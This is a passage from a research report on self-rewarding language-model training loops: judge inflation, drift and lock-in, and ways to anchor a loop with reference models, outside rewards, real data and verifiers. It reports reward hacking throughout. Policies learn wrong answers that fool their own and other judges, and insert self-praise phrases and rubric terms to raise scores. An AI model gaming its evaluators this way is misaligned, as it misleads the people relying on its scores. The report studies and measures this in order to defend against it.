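The gap can be zero even when the judge is inaccurate. If the policy's accuracy is 0.8 and the judge has an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.1, the two kinds of error cancel exactly. The gap can also change while the judge's error rates stay the same. With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.1, a fall in the policy's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.4 widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.14. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a growing difference between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores as the sign of reward hacking, on the grounds that a fixed bias only shifts a judge's curve by a constant. This holds for a bias that adds the same amount to every score but not for fixed error rates, so tracking FPR and FNR separately is safer.

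### Training on the model's own verdicts

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each of two rounds, the policy generated four answers to each of 128 training questions, and the same model scored them without a reference answer. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one for the same question and used DPO to make the policy favour the accepted one. Zhou used an answer key for separate test questions only to audit the result.

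The policy had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. This kept the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy near 20%, so there were many wrong answers the judge could mistakenly accept.

Across three seeds and 1,319 test questions, the pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The final gap between them was 0.735, close to its maximum of about 0.80. More than two-thirds of that gap existed before training, and training added about 0.23. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

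A control run replaced the judge's verdict with exact match against the answer key and kept the algorithm and data the same. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap changed by less than 0.01, so the inflation came from the judge's reward, not from DPO.

The judge shared the policy's weights, so it could have become more lenient as the policy trained. To test this, Zhou froze the original judge and had it score answers from before and after training. On a 128-question subset, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. Most of the inflation thus came from more convincing answers and would have occurred with a frozen judge too. The newly accepted errors were cleanly written, without padding, but arithmetically wrong. They were shorter on average than the earlier errors.

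Under the earlier definitions, this is drift that ends in a stall. Nothing outside the loop limited the pass rate, which stopped rising only near its maximum. By then the loop was also running short of training data, because a question yields a pair only if the judge accepts at least one of its four answers and rejects at least one other. If every answer passed independently with probability 0.716, about 73% of questions would yield a pair, compared with about 23% at a probability of 0.938.

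Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five seeds, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, while the other two showed no inflation. Since all five runs began from the same model, random variation determined which pass rates inflated, as in lock-in. But the runs lasted only two rounds, so the other two might have shown inflation later.

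### Other judges accept the same errors

An independent judge might catch errors that the policy learned to get past its own judge. Zhou had other models score the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers from before and after training. The table gives results for one seed on the full test set. Discrimination is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

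| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

The errors transferred least to Llama, whose acceptance of wrong answers rose by nine points. But it also accepted fewer right answers than before, so it too lost most of its ability to distinguish them from wrong ones.

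Zhou explains the ensemble's failure with a simple model. It assumes that every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer that looks more plausible, and that the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent. Zhou proved that, under these assumptions, making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the ensemble's false-positive rate with any voting rule in which an extra acceptance never causes a rejection. Whether real judges all respond to the same quality is an empirical question. After training, all three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent, so their errors are correlated.

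Using the ensemble as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge that took no part in training rose from 56% to 85%, while accuracy did not change.

### A judge that commits to its own answer

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain helped little. It still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, and counted an acceptance only if the two matched. This cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate answer throughout. Hiding the candidate answer completely gave a similar rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

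If the judge reaches its answer independently of the candidate, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, so the judge was not following its instruction to solve the problem independently and then compare.

Zhou also trained a policy on verdicts from the judge that could not see the candidate answer. Across three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented a gap between the judge's scores and the truth, but the policy's accuracy barely changed.

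The method may work partly because the judge reasons more, and not only because it is independent. The same model was right about 20% of the time as a policy with its reasoning suppressed and 93% of the time as a solver. In the Gemma experiment, the solving judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge for only 256, so the comparison changed both the judge's independence and how much it could reason.

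The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks by letting a judge choose among 16 candidate programs, without any training. The gap between the judge's pass rate for the selected programs and their true pass rate grew from 0.588 to 0.637 when a 1.7-billion-parameter judge committed first, but shrank from 0.378 to 0.227 when an 8-billion-parameter judge did.

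### Where the gap stays small

The gap of 0.735 depended on suppressed reasoning. When the 4-billion-parameter policy could reason normally on a related set of word problems, its accuracy was 0.836 and the gap after training was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy was 0.893 and the gap was −0.041.

A small gap between the judge's scores and the truth may only mean that the model gave few wrong answers. In the run with normal reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Large gaps can also occur without suppression if the task is hard for the model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that reasoned freely solved 30% of recent programming problems, and its verdicts overstated its accuracy by 27.5 points before any training.

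A large gap requires a lenient judge as well as low accuracy. When Zhou used Llama-3.1-8B as both policy and judge, the model accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and the gap grew less.

### Pairs that become too alike

Zhou's loop runs short of pairs when the judge accepts nearly everything. A loop that always pairs its highest- and lowest-scoring answers does not have this problem, but the pairs can become less informative. For one pair, the DPO gradient is proportional to

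∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l).

If the chosen answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l affect the weights in nearly the same way, the terms almost cancel.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bounds this difference by a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete, and the constant can differ from pair to pair. The theorem makes the cancellation plausible but does not prove that a training loop will stop.

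In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained for four self-rewarding rounds, and GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold, and their internal representations became more similar. The paper describes this as a collapse of training, but the model kept improving on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Its win rate was 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after successive rounds. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, its score slipped from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round, which is at most the beginning of a stall.

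The remedy in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* takes the two answers in each pair from different stages of training. The rejected answer is the starting model's worst if it scores below the current model's worst. The method also trains a temporary "future" model and uses its best answer as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this method, which took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds, gave a win rate of 29.4%. Most of the gain came from the rejected answers, as the method reached 29.1% after four rounds without the future model. The paper's conference version adds that the approach also helped in online reinforcement learning on mathematics.

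The starting model is a fixed source of bad examples, but it does not anchor the loop, because the current model still assigns every score. Better scores from an outside 13-billion-parameter judge brought a separate gain, raising the win rate to 28.9% for ordinary self-rewarding and 35.4% for the new method.

### Labels that change between rounds

As answers become closer in quality, the judge is more likely to rank them wrongly. Suppose the noise in the judge's comparison is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the initial difference in quality between two answers. The judge then picks the worse answer 16% of the time. If the difference shrinks to a ninth of its initial size and the noise stays the same, the error rate rises to 46%, close to the 50% expected from random labels.

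In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue that self-rewarding loops rely too heavily on labels the model generates itself. They considered their models, at about 7 billion parameters, too weak to grade answers when prompted, so their judge scores each answer by log π_t(y) − log π_0(y), which measures how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the starting model.

CREAM has the previous round's model rank the same five answers and compares the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of answers is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The consistency rate C is the average of (τ + 1)/2 over all prompts. Training then minimises

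C · (DPO loss) + (1 − C) · (DPO loss with the pair reversed).

For a given pair, plain DPO can always lower its loss by raising the policy's implied probability that the chosen answer is better. The mixed loss is lowest when that probability equals C. If the two rounds agree on only half the comparisons, C is one half, and training on the pair favors neither answer.

The table shows Llama-3's average accuracy on five benchmarks over five rounds of preference training.

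| Round | Plain self-rewarding (%) | CREAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
| 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
| 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

The plain loop seems to have drifted. From the second round on, it lost 0.3, 1.4, 3.8 and then 7.0 points. A feedback gain above 1 would produce accelerating losses like these, although Wang, He and colleagues did not measure the gain. CREAM peaked in round 3 and lost less than a point afterwards.

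Agreement between rounds doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that repeats its mistakes is also consistent. In one comparison of successive models, the consistency rate was 0.46 for the plain loop and 0.92 for CREAM, but CREAM's accuracy at ranking pairs stayed at or below 70%. CREAM's stability could therefore come from locking in the judge's errors.

For the weaker Llama-2, consistency did not make up for the lack of outside information about which answers were correct. Over two rounds, plain self-rewarding lowered its average accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. With an outside reward model that also used the benchmarks' labels, Llama-2 reached 59.4%.

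The consistency rate can also fall below one half, and the mixed loss then favours the answer that the judge ranked lower. This apparently happened in CREAM's first round, when the rate averaged 0.39, which Wang, He and colleagues consider acceptable. One likely cause is that no earlier judge existed, so they compared the new score with the starting model's plain log-probability, a quantity that the new score subtracts.

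They also offer a proof that self-rewarding converges because relabelling the pairs and retraining the policy each lower the same loss. But the loss is an average over answers from the current policy, so the loss function changes whenever the policy does. The proof therefore applies only to a fixed set of answers, not to the loop they ran.

### Answers that praise themselves

When a task has no single right answer, a policy can raise its score by describing its own work as good. The Qwen Team observed this while training *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts what a computer system will return after an AI agent acts on it. A language-model judge scored each prediction against five criteria. The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

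The team combined the judge's score, weighted at 90%, with a rule-based correctness check, weighted at 10%. They also told the judge to grade predictable content by exact match and gave it only the final prediction. They did not report how much self-praise had raised the scores or how much each change helped.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect by creating the bias themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on a frozen judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any response that praised itself. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit the bonus at about step 478. Its score on a separate test of instruction following fell from 31.7% before training to 23.7% after, while training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3%. On medical questions, the corresponding score fell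 from 42.8% to 36.1% with the bonus and rose to 47.4% without it.

On the instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit a bonus for particular words much earlier, at about step 116. Early in training, responses with those words were slightly more likely to be good, while self-praising responses were less likely to be good. Training for quality may therefore have made the favoured words more common before this exploitation began. A short run may end before the policy exploits a bias like the one toward self-praise.

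Asking the judge for evidence is a partial defence. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), responses increasingly claimed to meet the grading criteria even when they lacked the requested explanation. Scores fell under a revised prompt with instructions for the judge to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion.

### How many hidden labels an audit needs

A handful of labelled answers would reveal a gap as large as Zhou's, but smaller gaps need more labelled answers to detect. For each audited answer, let d be the judge's verdict (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected) minus the truth (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Then d is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 when the judge is correct. The average of d is the gap g, and its variance is q − g², where q is the share of answers the judge gets wrong.

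For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the usual normal approximation gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (q − g²)/g² = 7.84 · (q − g²)/g².

If the judge is wrong on 20% of answers and the gap is 5 points, n = 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.0025)/0.0025, or about 620 labels.

| Judge's overall error rate | Labels to detect a 5-point gap | Labels to detect a 10-point gap |
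|---|---|---|
| 10% | 306 | 71 |
| 20% | 620 | 149 |
| 30% | 933 | 228 |

At a 20% error rate, an audit of 128 answers, the size Zhou used for many of the comparisons, can reliably detect gaps of about 11 points. An audit of the full test set of 1,319 can detect gaps of about 3.4 points. These numbers assume one answer per question, with questions drawn at random.

Detecting a change in the gap takes more labels than measuring it once, because both measurements are noisy. With separate samples and a variance of 0.19 at each of two checkpoints, detecting a 5-point increase takes about 1,200 labels per checkpoint, and detecting a 10-point increase takes about 300. Using the same questions at both checkpoints usually reduces these numbers.

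Repeated audits also raise the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing each at 0.5% keeps the overall chance below 5%, but raises the number of labels needed in the example from 620 to about 1,050. The audit also requires labels that developers don't use in training decisions. If developers use them to choose which checkpoint to keep, the chosen checkpoint's measured accuracy will tend to be too high, as in Hu and Tang's experiments with reused test items, and the audit will understate the gap.

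## What keeps a loop anchored

Labels that developers hold back for an audit can reveal drift, but they cannot prevent it, because they are not used in training. An anchor has to affect the training update, through the reference model, the reward or the training data.

### A fixed reference model

Suppose the reward is again the policy's own log-probability, log π_t. With a rolling reference, each round multiplied the exponent on π_0 by 1 + β, so it grew without limit. If the reference is fixed at the starting model, the ideal update is

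π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_0(y) · π_t(y)^β.

If π_t is proportional to π_0^e, then π_{t+1} is proportional to π_0^(1+βe), so the exponent follows

e → 1 + βe,

starting from 1. For β below 1 it settles at 1/(1 − β). At β = 1 it grows by 1 every round, and for larger β it grows exponentially. The table applies this calculation, made here for the ideal update, to the earlier example with starting probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

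| β | Final exponent | Wrong | Right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.407 | 0.351 | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.464 | 0.355 | 0.181 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.786 | 0.207 | 0.007 |
| 1 or more | no limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For β below 1, the log-odds between any two answers converge to 1/(1 − β) times their reference value, whatever policy the loop starts from. This is Hardt's retraining formula with α = 1 and a feedback gain of β. The loop is therefore anchored to the reference model. If the reference model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, so does the final policy, for every β below 1.

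A β below 1 means a KL coefficient above 1, but majority-vote training commonly uses about 0.001. At that value, one ideal round would raise the exponent from 1 to 1,001. Real runs take longer because they move in small gradient steps, but a typical penalty would not stop this loop from locking in.

A judge's influence is easier to limit when its scores are bounded. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the ideal update with a fixed reference never moves the log-odds between two answers more than β from their reference value, even if the judge changes every round. At β = 1, an answer that is ten times less likely than another under the reference model stays less likely after the update. At β = 1,000, the bound is too loose to be useful.

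### An outside reward

A reward from outside the loop can change the order of the answers. Let the reference roll again, and let the reward be

(1 − w) · log π_t(y) + w · R(y),

where R is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. Let L be the wrong answer's lead, meaning its log-odds against the right answer. The ideal update gives

L_{t+1} = L_t + β · [(1 − w)L_t − w].

If the wrong answer's lead, L, is below w/(1 − w), it shrinks and the loop corrects itself. If L is above that threshold, it grows and the wrong answer locks in. β affects only the speed. In the three-answer example, L is ln(0.40/0.35) = 0.134, so w must exceed about 0.118 for the loop to correct itself. These thresholds were also calculated for this report.

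| Wrong answer | Right answer | Lead L | Outside weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.118 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.288 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.687 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.821 |

The later an outside reward is introduced, the more weight it needs. If the example runs on self-reward alone at β = 0.1, the lead reaches 0.90 after 20 rounds, and an outside reward introduced then would need a weight of 0.473. After 40 rounds, the lead reaches 6.04 and the outside reward would need a weight of 0.858.

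An unreliable checker also needs more weight. If it accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability f, the threshold becomes w(a − f)/(1 − w). With a − f = 0.3, the required weight in the example rises from 0.118 to 0.308.

A fixed reference can work against the outside reward by continually pulling the policy back towards the wrong answer. At β = 0.5, the right answer ends in the lead only if w exceeds L₀/β, where L₀ is the wrong answer's lead under the reference. This threshold is 0.267 in the example. But with a fixed reference, the final policy no longer depends on where training started.

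If the self-reward is a majority vote, the threshold is 1/2 regardless of the lead, because a wrong majority answer earns 1 − w and the right answer earns w. All these thresholds assume that every prompt receives both rewards. In practice, the outside check often covers only some prompts, and its effect on the rest depends on how training generalises.

### Real data in every round

An anchor can also enter through the training data. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a model that repeatedly retrains on a fixed set of real data plus its own samples, with λ samples for every real item. No judge selects the samples. Let θ* be the parameters that best fit the real distribution. Their theorem uses three constants:

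- ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best model's distribution.
- α is the least curvature of the average log-likelihood at θ*.
- L limits how fast the curvature of the log-likelihood varies from one data point to another.

They proved that if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2,

retraining converges to θ* from any starting point close enough to it. If the model can represent the data perfectly, ε is zero and up to a third of the training data may be synthetic.

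*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) relaxed the condition to λ < α/(2Lε), provided Lε < α. If Lε/α = 0.1, the original condition allows up to 31% synthetic data and the relaxed one allows up to 83%.

The case ε = 0 shows why real data help. Near θ*, each new set of parameters is approximately a weighted average of θ* and the current parameters, with the synthetic share, λ/(1 + λ), as the weight on the current ones. This share is the feedback gain, and it stays below 1 as long as any real data remain. Finite samples add an error in every round, and in the bound of Bertrand and colleagues the accumulated error can reach at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the error from one round, where ρ is the contraction rate. A judge's repeated bias accumulated in the same way in the linear model.

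In their experiments, every image generator trained only on its own output diverged. When real data was mixed in, one diffusion model remained stable on small photographs even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, but on faces it was stable only for λ below 0.5.

### Real data with a judge

Ferbach and colleagues then added a judge that picks one of K samples in each round, with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the sample's reward. The next model trains on the picks. Without real data, the model converges to the outputs with the highest reward. For very large K, t rounds are equivalent to one regularised update from the starting model with β = t.

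Mixing in reference data limits this movement. If the loop starts at the reference distribution and λ < 1/(K − 1), they proved that

KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

The condition means that curated samples make up less than 1/K of the data.

The theorem assumes a fixed reward, but its bound can be extended to a changing judge. When a judge picks one of K candidates, a response can be at most K times as common among the picks as among the samples, whatever the judge prefers. If each new model fits its training mixture exactly, no response ever becomes more than 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times as likely as it was in the reference data, where λ is the ratio of curated to reference data. With two candidates and a quarter of the data curated, that factor is 1.5. This limit applies to any judge, so it restricts the improvement from a good judge as well as the harm from a corrupted one.

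*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which the judges are users whose preferences move, after each round, towards the average features of the model's output. With no reference data, every possible output can become a resting point, and the loop locks in to one that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' preferences. The paper proves that with enough reference data, the loop has a single resting point and reaches it from any starting point. This holds even though the judge has no outside information of its own, because the reference data anchor the policy, which then anchors the judge.

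Keeping a loop anchored may require nearly all of its training data to come from outside the loop. With the judge held fixed, a general sensitivity bound guarantees that retraining is a contraction only if the curated share of the data is below 1/[2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ))], where τ measures how sharply users discriminate. At τ = 1, this limit is 0.7%. The bound is probably very conservative, but it gives no guarantee for loops that train mostly on their own output.

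Selecting synthetic data with several different reward functions may, like real data, prevent collapse onto a few outputs. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this selection can lead to a stable distribution that keeps some probability on the outputs each function scores highest. This preserves diversity, but it guarantees accuracy only if the reward functions favour correct answers.

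### Verifiers that filter synthetic data

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out where a loop settles if a fixed but imperfect verifier filters its data. The paper uses linear regression with true coefficients θ*. The verifier accepts a synthetic data point (x, y) if y is close enough to its own prediction x·θ_c, and the next model trains only on accepted points.

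The estimate provably converges to θ_c, the centre of the verifier's beliefs, if the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, even when the verifier's tolerance is wide enough to include the true value. Acceptance is symmetric around θ_c, so filtering removes more points on the side of the current estimate farther from θ_c and pulls each new estimate towards it. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

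A biased verifier can still help at first, because filtering reduces the random error left by a small real dataset, and this benefit can outweigh the bias. Later the random error is nearly gone but the bias remains, so accuracy levels off or falls.

Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. Its error score, where lower is better, reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the verifier had learned from those same 60,000 images, so it carried much of their information into the loop. Verifiers trained on less data led to an early plateau or to worse images.

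### Tool-checked votes

Running code is one way to bring outside evidence into majority-vote training. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a policy write 64 solutions to each unlabelled problem. A separate 1.5-billion-parameter coding model translated each solution into a short Python program and ran it. If the output matched the solution's answer, that solution counted as several votes instead of one (five in their main example).

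On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% with checked votes and 15.8% with plain ones. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference is only 1.5 problems on average, but checked votes also scored higher in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. About half of the AIME gain came from running the code, since accuracy was 18.3% when the coding model judged solutions without executing anything.

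The checker was quite unreliable. It classified 73% of this policy's solutions correctly, a lower accuracy than it would have had by rejecting everything, and fewer than 40% of the solutions it approved were right. The published error figures imply that it approved about half of the right solutions and between a fifth and a quarter of the wrong ones. It was therefore still more likely to approve a right solution than a wrong one, which is what the vote needs.

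When each approved solution counted as five votes, a right solution carried about 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one about 1.9. If the checker's errors don't depend on which answer a solution gives, the right answer gets the most votes on average unless some wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times as common as the right one. The check can therefore correct a narrow wrong majority but not a large one, as in the calculation with an outside reward.

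Giving approved solutions extra weight was more reliable than discarding every unapproved one, plausibly because discarding them throws away half of the correct solutions. A checker with only 0.5 billion parameters made the vote less stable than having no checker.

Checked votes also worked on logic puzzles, though the gain again depended on a tool suited to the task. Liao and colleagues replaced Python with a constraint solver. Plain majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with solver-checked votes raised it to 78.5%.

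### Choosing which labels to buy

Where no tool can check an answer, developers can pay for labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested training with a limited label budget. They trained Qwen3 base models on DAPO for two passes and allowed true answers for 20% of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) |
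|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with a 20% label budget | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Labels for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random 20% of the problems made almost no difference, and most of those runs still collapsed, because wrong votes on the other 80% kept pushing the policy toward wrong answers. Training on the labelled 20% alone worked better than also training on the rest with their votes.

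CARE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, sorts problems with two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the vote on each problem is right, and CARE keeps the votes it rates most trustworthy. The second estimates how much a true label would change the update on each remaining problem. CARE buys labels where the expected change is largest and discards the other problems. For the 4B model, keeping the votes on 25% of problems worked best. CARE bought labels for another 20% and discarded the remaining 55%. It also trains the classifiers on the purchased labels, which keeps their estimates tied to the truth as the policy changes.

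The change a label makes is the distance between the GRPO advantages computed from the true label and those computed from the majority vote. Suppose five of eight samples give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. The true label reverses the sign of every advantage, and the distance is 2√8, or about 5.7, the largest possible. If none of the eight samples is right, the true label only sets the advantages to zero, and the distance is about 2.8. Labels are therefore most valuable when the right answer is among the samples but outvoted.

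Good selection alone was not enough. Wang and colleagues chose the labels using the true distances, which a real developer would not have, but the 8B model still reached only 39.5% when the remaining problems kept their votes. CARE did better with estimated distances, so much of its advantage probably came from removing untrustworthy votes.

### From mathematics to open-ended tasks

Answer keys and code execution can anchor a loop in mathematics and programming. For essays or advice, a loop could use them only indirectly, if learning to solve checkable problems also made the model a better judge of other work.

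Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test in *URPO*. They trained one model on equal parts reasoning problems with known answers, sets of responses ranked by people or other models, and open-ended instructions. For each instruction, the model wrote eight responses and scored them itself. It trained on only the first two kinds of data for 100 steps before its own scores began to count. They used no KL penalty, so any anchoring had to come from the data.

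Qwen2.5-7B did better with the full mixture than when a separate, frozen reward model scored the open-ended responses. Its AlpacaEval score was 44.8 rather than 42.2, and its average on mathematics was 35.7 rather than 32.7.

Removing parts of the training mixture shows which data the judge learned from. The table gives the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, the earlier version of RewardBench 2.

| Training data | Judge's RewardBench score |
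|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 |
| Reasoning and self-scored instructions | 62.4 |
| Rankings and self-scored instructions | 84.7 |
| Rankings and reasoning | 85.2 |

The judge did well when trained with the rankings, even without reasoning problems. When it had answer keys for mathematics and code but no rankings, it scored only five points above the base model, and its score on safety comparisons fell from 65.8 to 61.4. In this experiment, the answer keys therefore did little to improve how it judged other work. Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement in judging partly to the policy and judge evolving together, but their headline score of 85.2 comes from a training mixture with no self-scored instructions.

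Moonshot AI's Kimi Team relied on this kind of transfer when training Kimi K2 in 2025. A critic used written rubrics to compare the policy's responses to open-ended prompts. The team kept updating the critic on the policy's attempts at tasks with verifiable answers, so that its more subjective judgments would benefit from objective results. These updates kept giving the critic outside information, but URPO's results suggest that checkable tasks may not be enough without preference data. Kimi K2's critic had also learned from preference datasets before reinforcement learning began.

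Some developers use no outside labels and train the judge to be consistent with itself. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to compare two responses, using labels computed from the judge's own verdicts. To label a pair, it adds the average of eight current verdicts, each 1 or −1, to the average of all earlier labels for that pair, and takes the sign of the sum. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way improved from 70.9% to 73.5% on average across five benchmarks, compared with 72.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning on true labels.

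Like CREAM, this rule can lock in a judge's early mistakes. If all earlier labels for a pair are −1, eight unanimous verdicts of 1 only bring the sum to zero, so the pair gets no label that round. Its label can turn positive only in a later round. Training made four passes through the data, which left little time to reverse an early error.

Fresh labels on the open-ended tasks themselves are a more direct anchor. In each round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the larger reward model that stood in for human judgement labelled responses from the latest policy. These labels trained the judge on the kinds of responses the policy had begun to produce.

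In experiments where a larger model supplied new labels each round, over-optimisation tended to decrease as the judge learned the larger model's preferences. Over-optimisation here means that the judge's scores rise without a matching rise in the larger model's scores. The improvement per round also became smaller, and new labels did not always repair earlier damage to the policy. These labels anchored the loop to the larger model rather than to people. If the larger model's preferences differ from people's, its labels reproduce the difference in every round.

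## Experiments that compare trained judges with frozen ones

Outside labels can limit the harm a changing judge does, but a developer could avoid some of that harm by freezing the judge. The argument for updating it is that a frozen judge eventually limits what the policy can learn. Several recent experiments test this by training a policy once with an updated judge and once with a frozen one.

### The first self-rewarding loops

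Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written examples and then ran two rounds of self-rewarding DPO. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. The researchers also measured how often the judge ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

| Stage | Agreement with human rankings (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example answers only | 65.1 |
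| Fine-tuned on grading examples as well | 78.7 |
| After one self-rewarding round | 80.4 |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 81.7 |

The grading examples drew on human rankings, so 13.6 points of the judge's improvement came from human data and only 3.0 from the loop. The policy's win rate roughly doubled over the same two rounds, but training against a judge frozen at 78.7% agreement might have produced much of that gain.

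In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained the judging role more directly. The model compared its own gradings as well as its answers, and training favoured the gradings it preferred. Shi and colleagues report that the method's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 23.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before this training to 34.2%, 36.4% and 37.5% over three rounds. The gain per round therefore shrank from 11.1 points to 2.2 and then 1.1. On Arena-Hard, nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Iterative DPO, which scores answers with a separate reward model and does not retrain it, reached 47.2% on AlpacaEval in the same comparison, so starting with a good judge apparently helped more than having the judge keep learning from itself.

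### Why a frozen judge might stop helping

As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike in quality, and a judge with broad criteria may give them all similar scores. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) expresses this argument as a formula. If a policy gives answer i a share α_i of its probability and the judge scores that answer E_i, the average score is Σ α_i E_i. Moving a little probability from answer j to answer i changes the average at the rate E_i − E_j, so the move doesn't raise the average if the judge scores the two answers equally.

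The formula is exact for the average score, but GRPO rescales scores within each group. Two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 receive advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. Under GRPO, a small gap is therefore a problem only when it is smaller than the judge's errors or when it is zero. The judge has to rank close answers correctly, and larger gaps alone do not help.

In the DynamicRubric method, a judge can easily be rewarded for telling answers apart without identifying the better ones. A trained model reads a set of answers and writes yes/no criteria for them, and a frozen verifier applies the criteria. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward for that criterion is v(1 − v), which is 0.25 when half the answers meet it and zero when all of them do. A criterion about headings therefore gets the same reward as one about factual errors if both split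 the answers evenly. Reversing every verdict doesn't change the reward either. To address this, the method adds a second reward for criteria that put a separate list of already ranked answers in the right order. As with the rankings in URPO, this outside information determines which distinctions count as improvements.

### Ten rounds of J-Zero

*J-Zero* (August 2026) trains its judge on labels that do not depend on the judge's own scores. One kind of label ranks the solver's answer above the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer well. The other kind ranks a combined answer above the solver's direct one. To produce the combined answer, the challenger splits the task into a few parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results.

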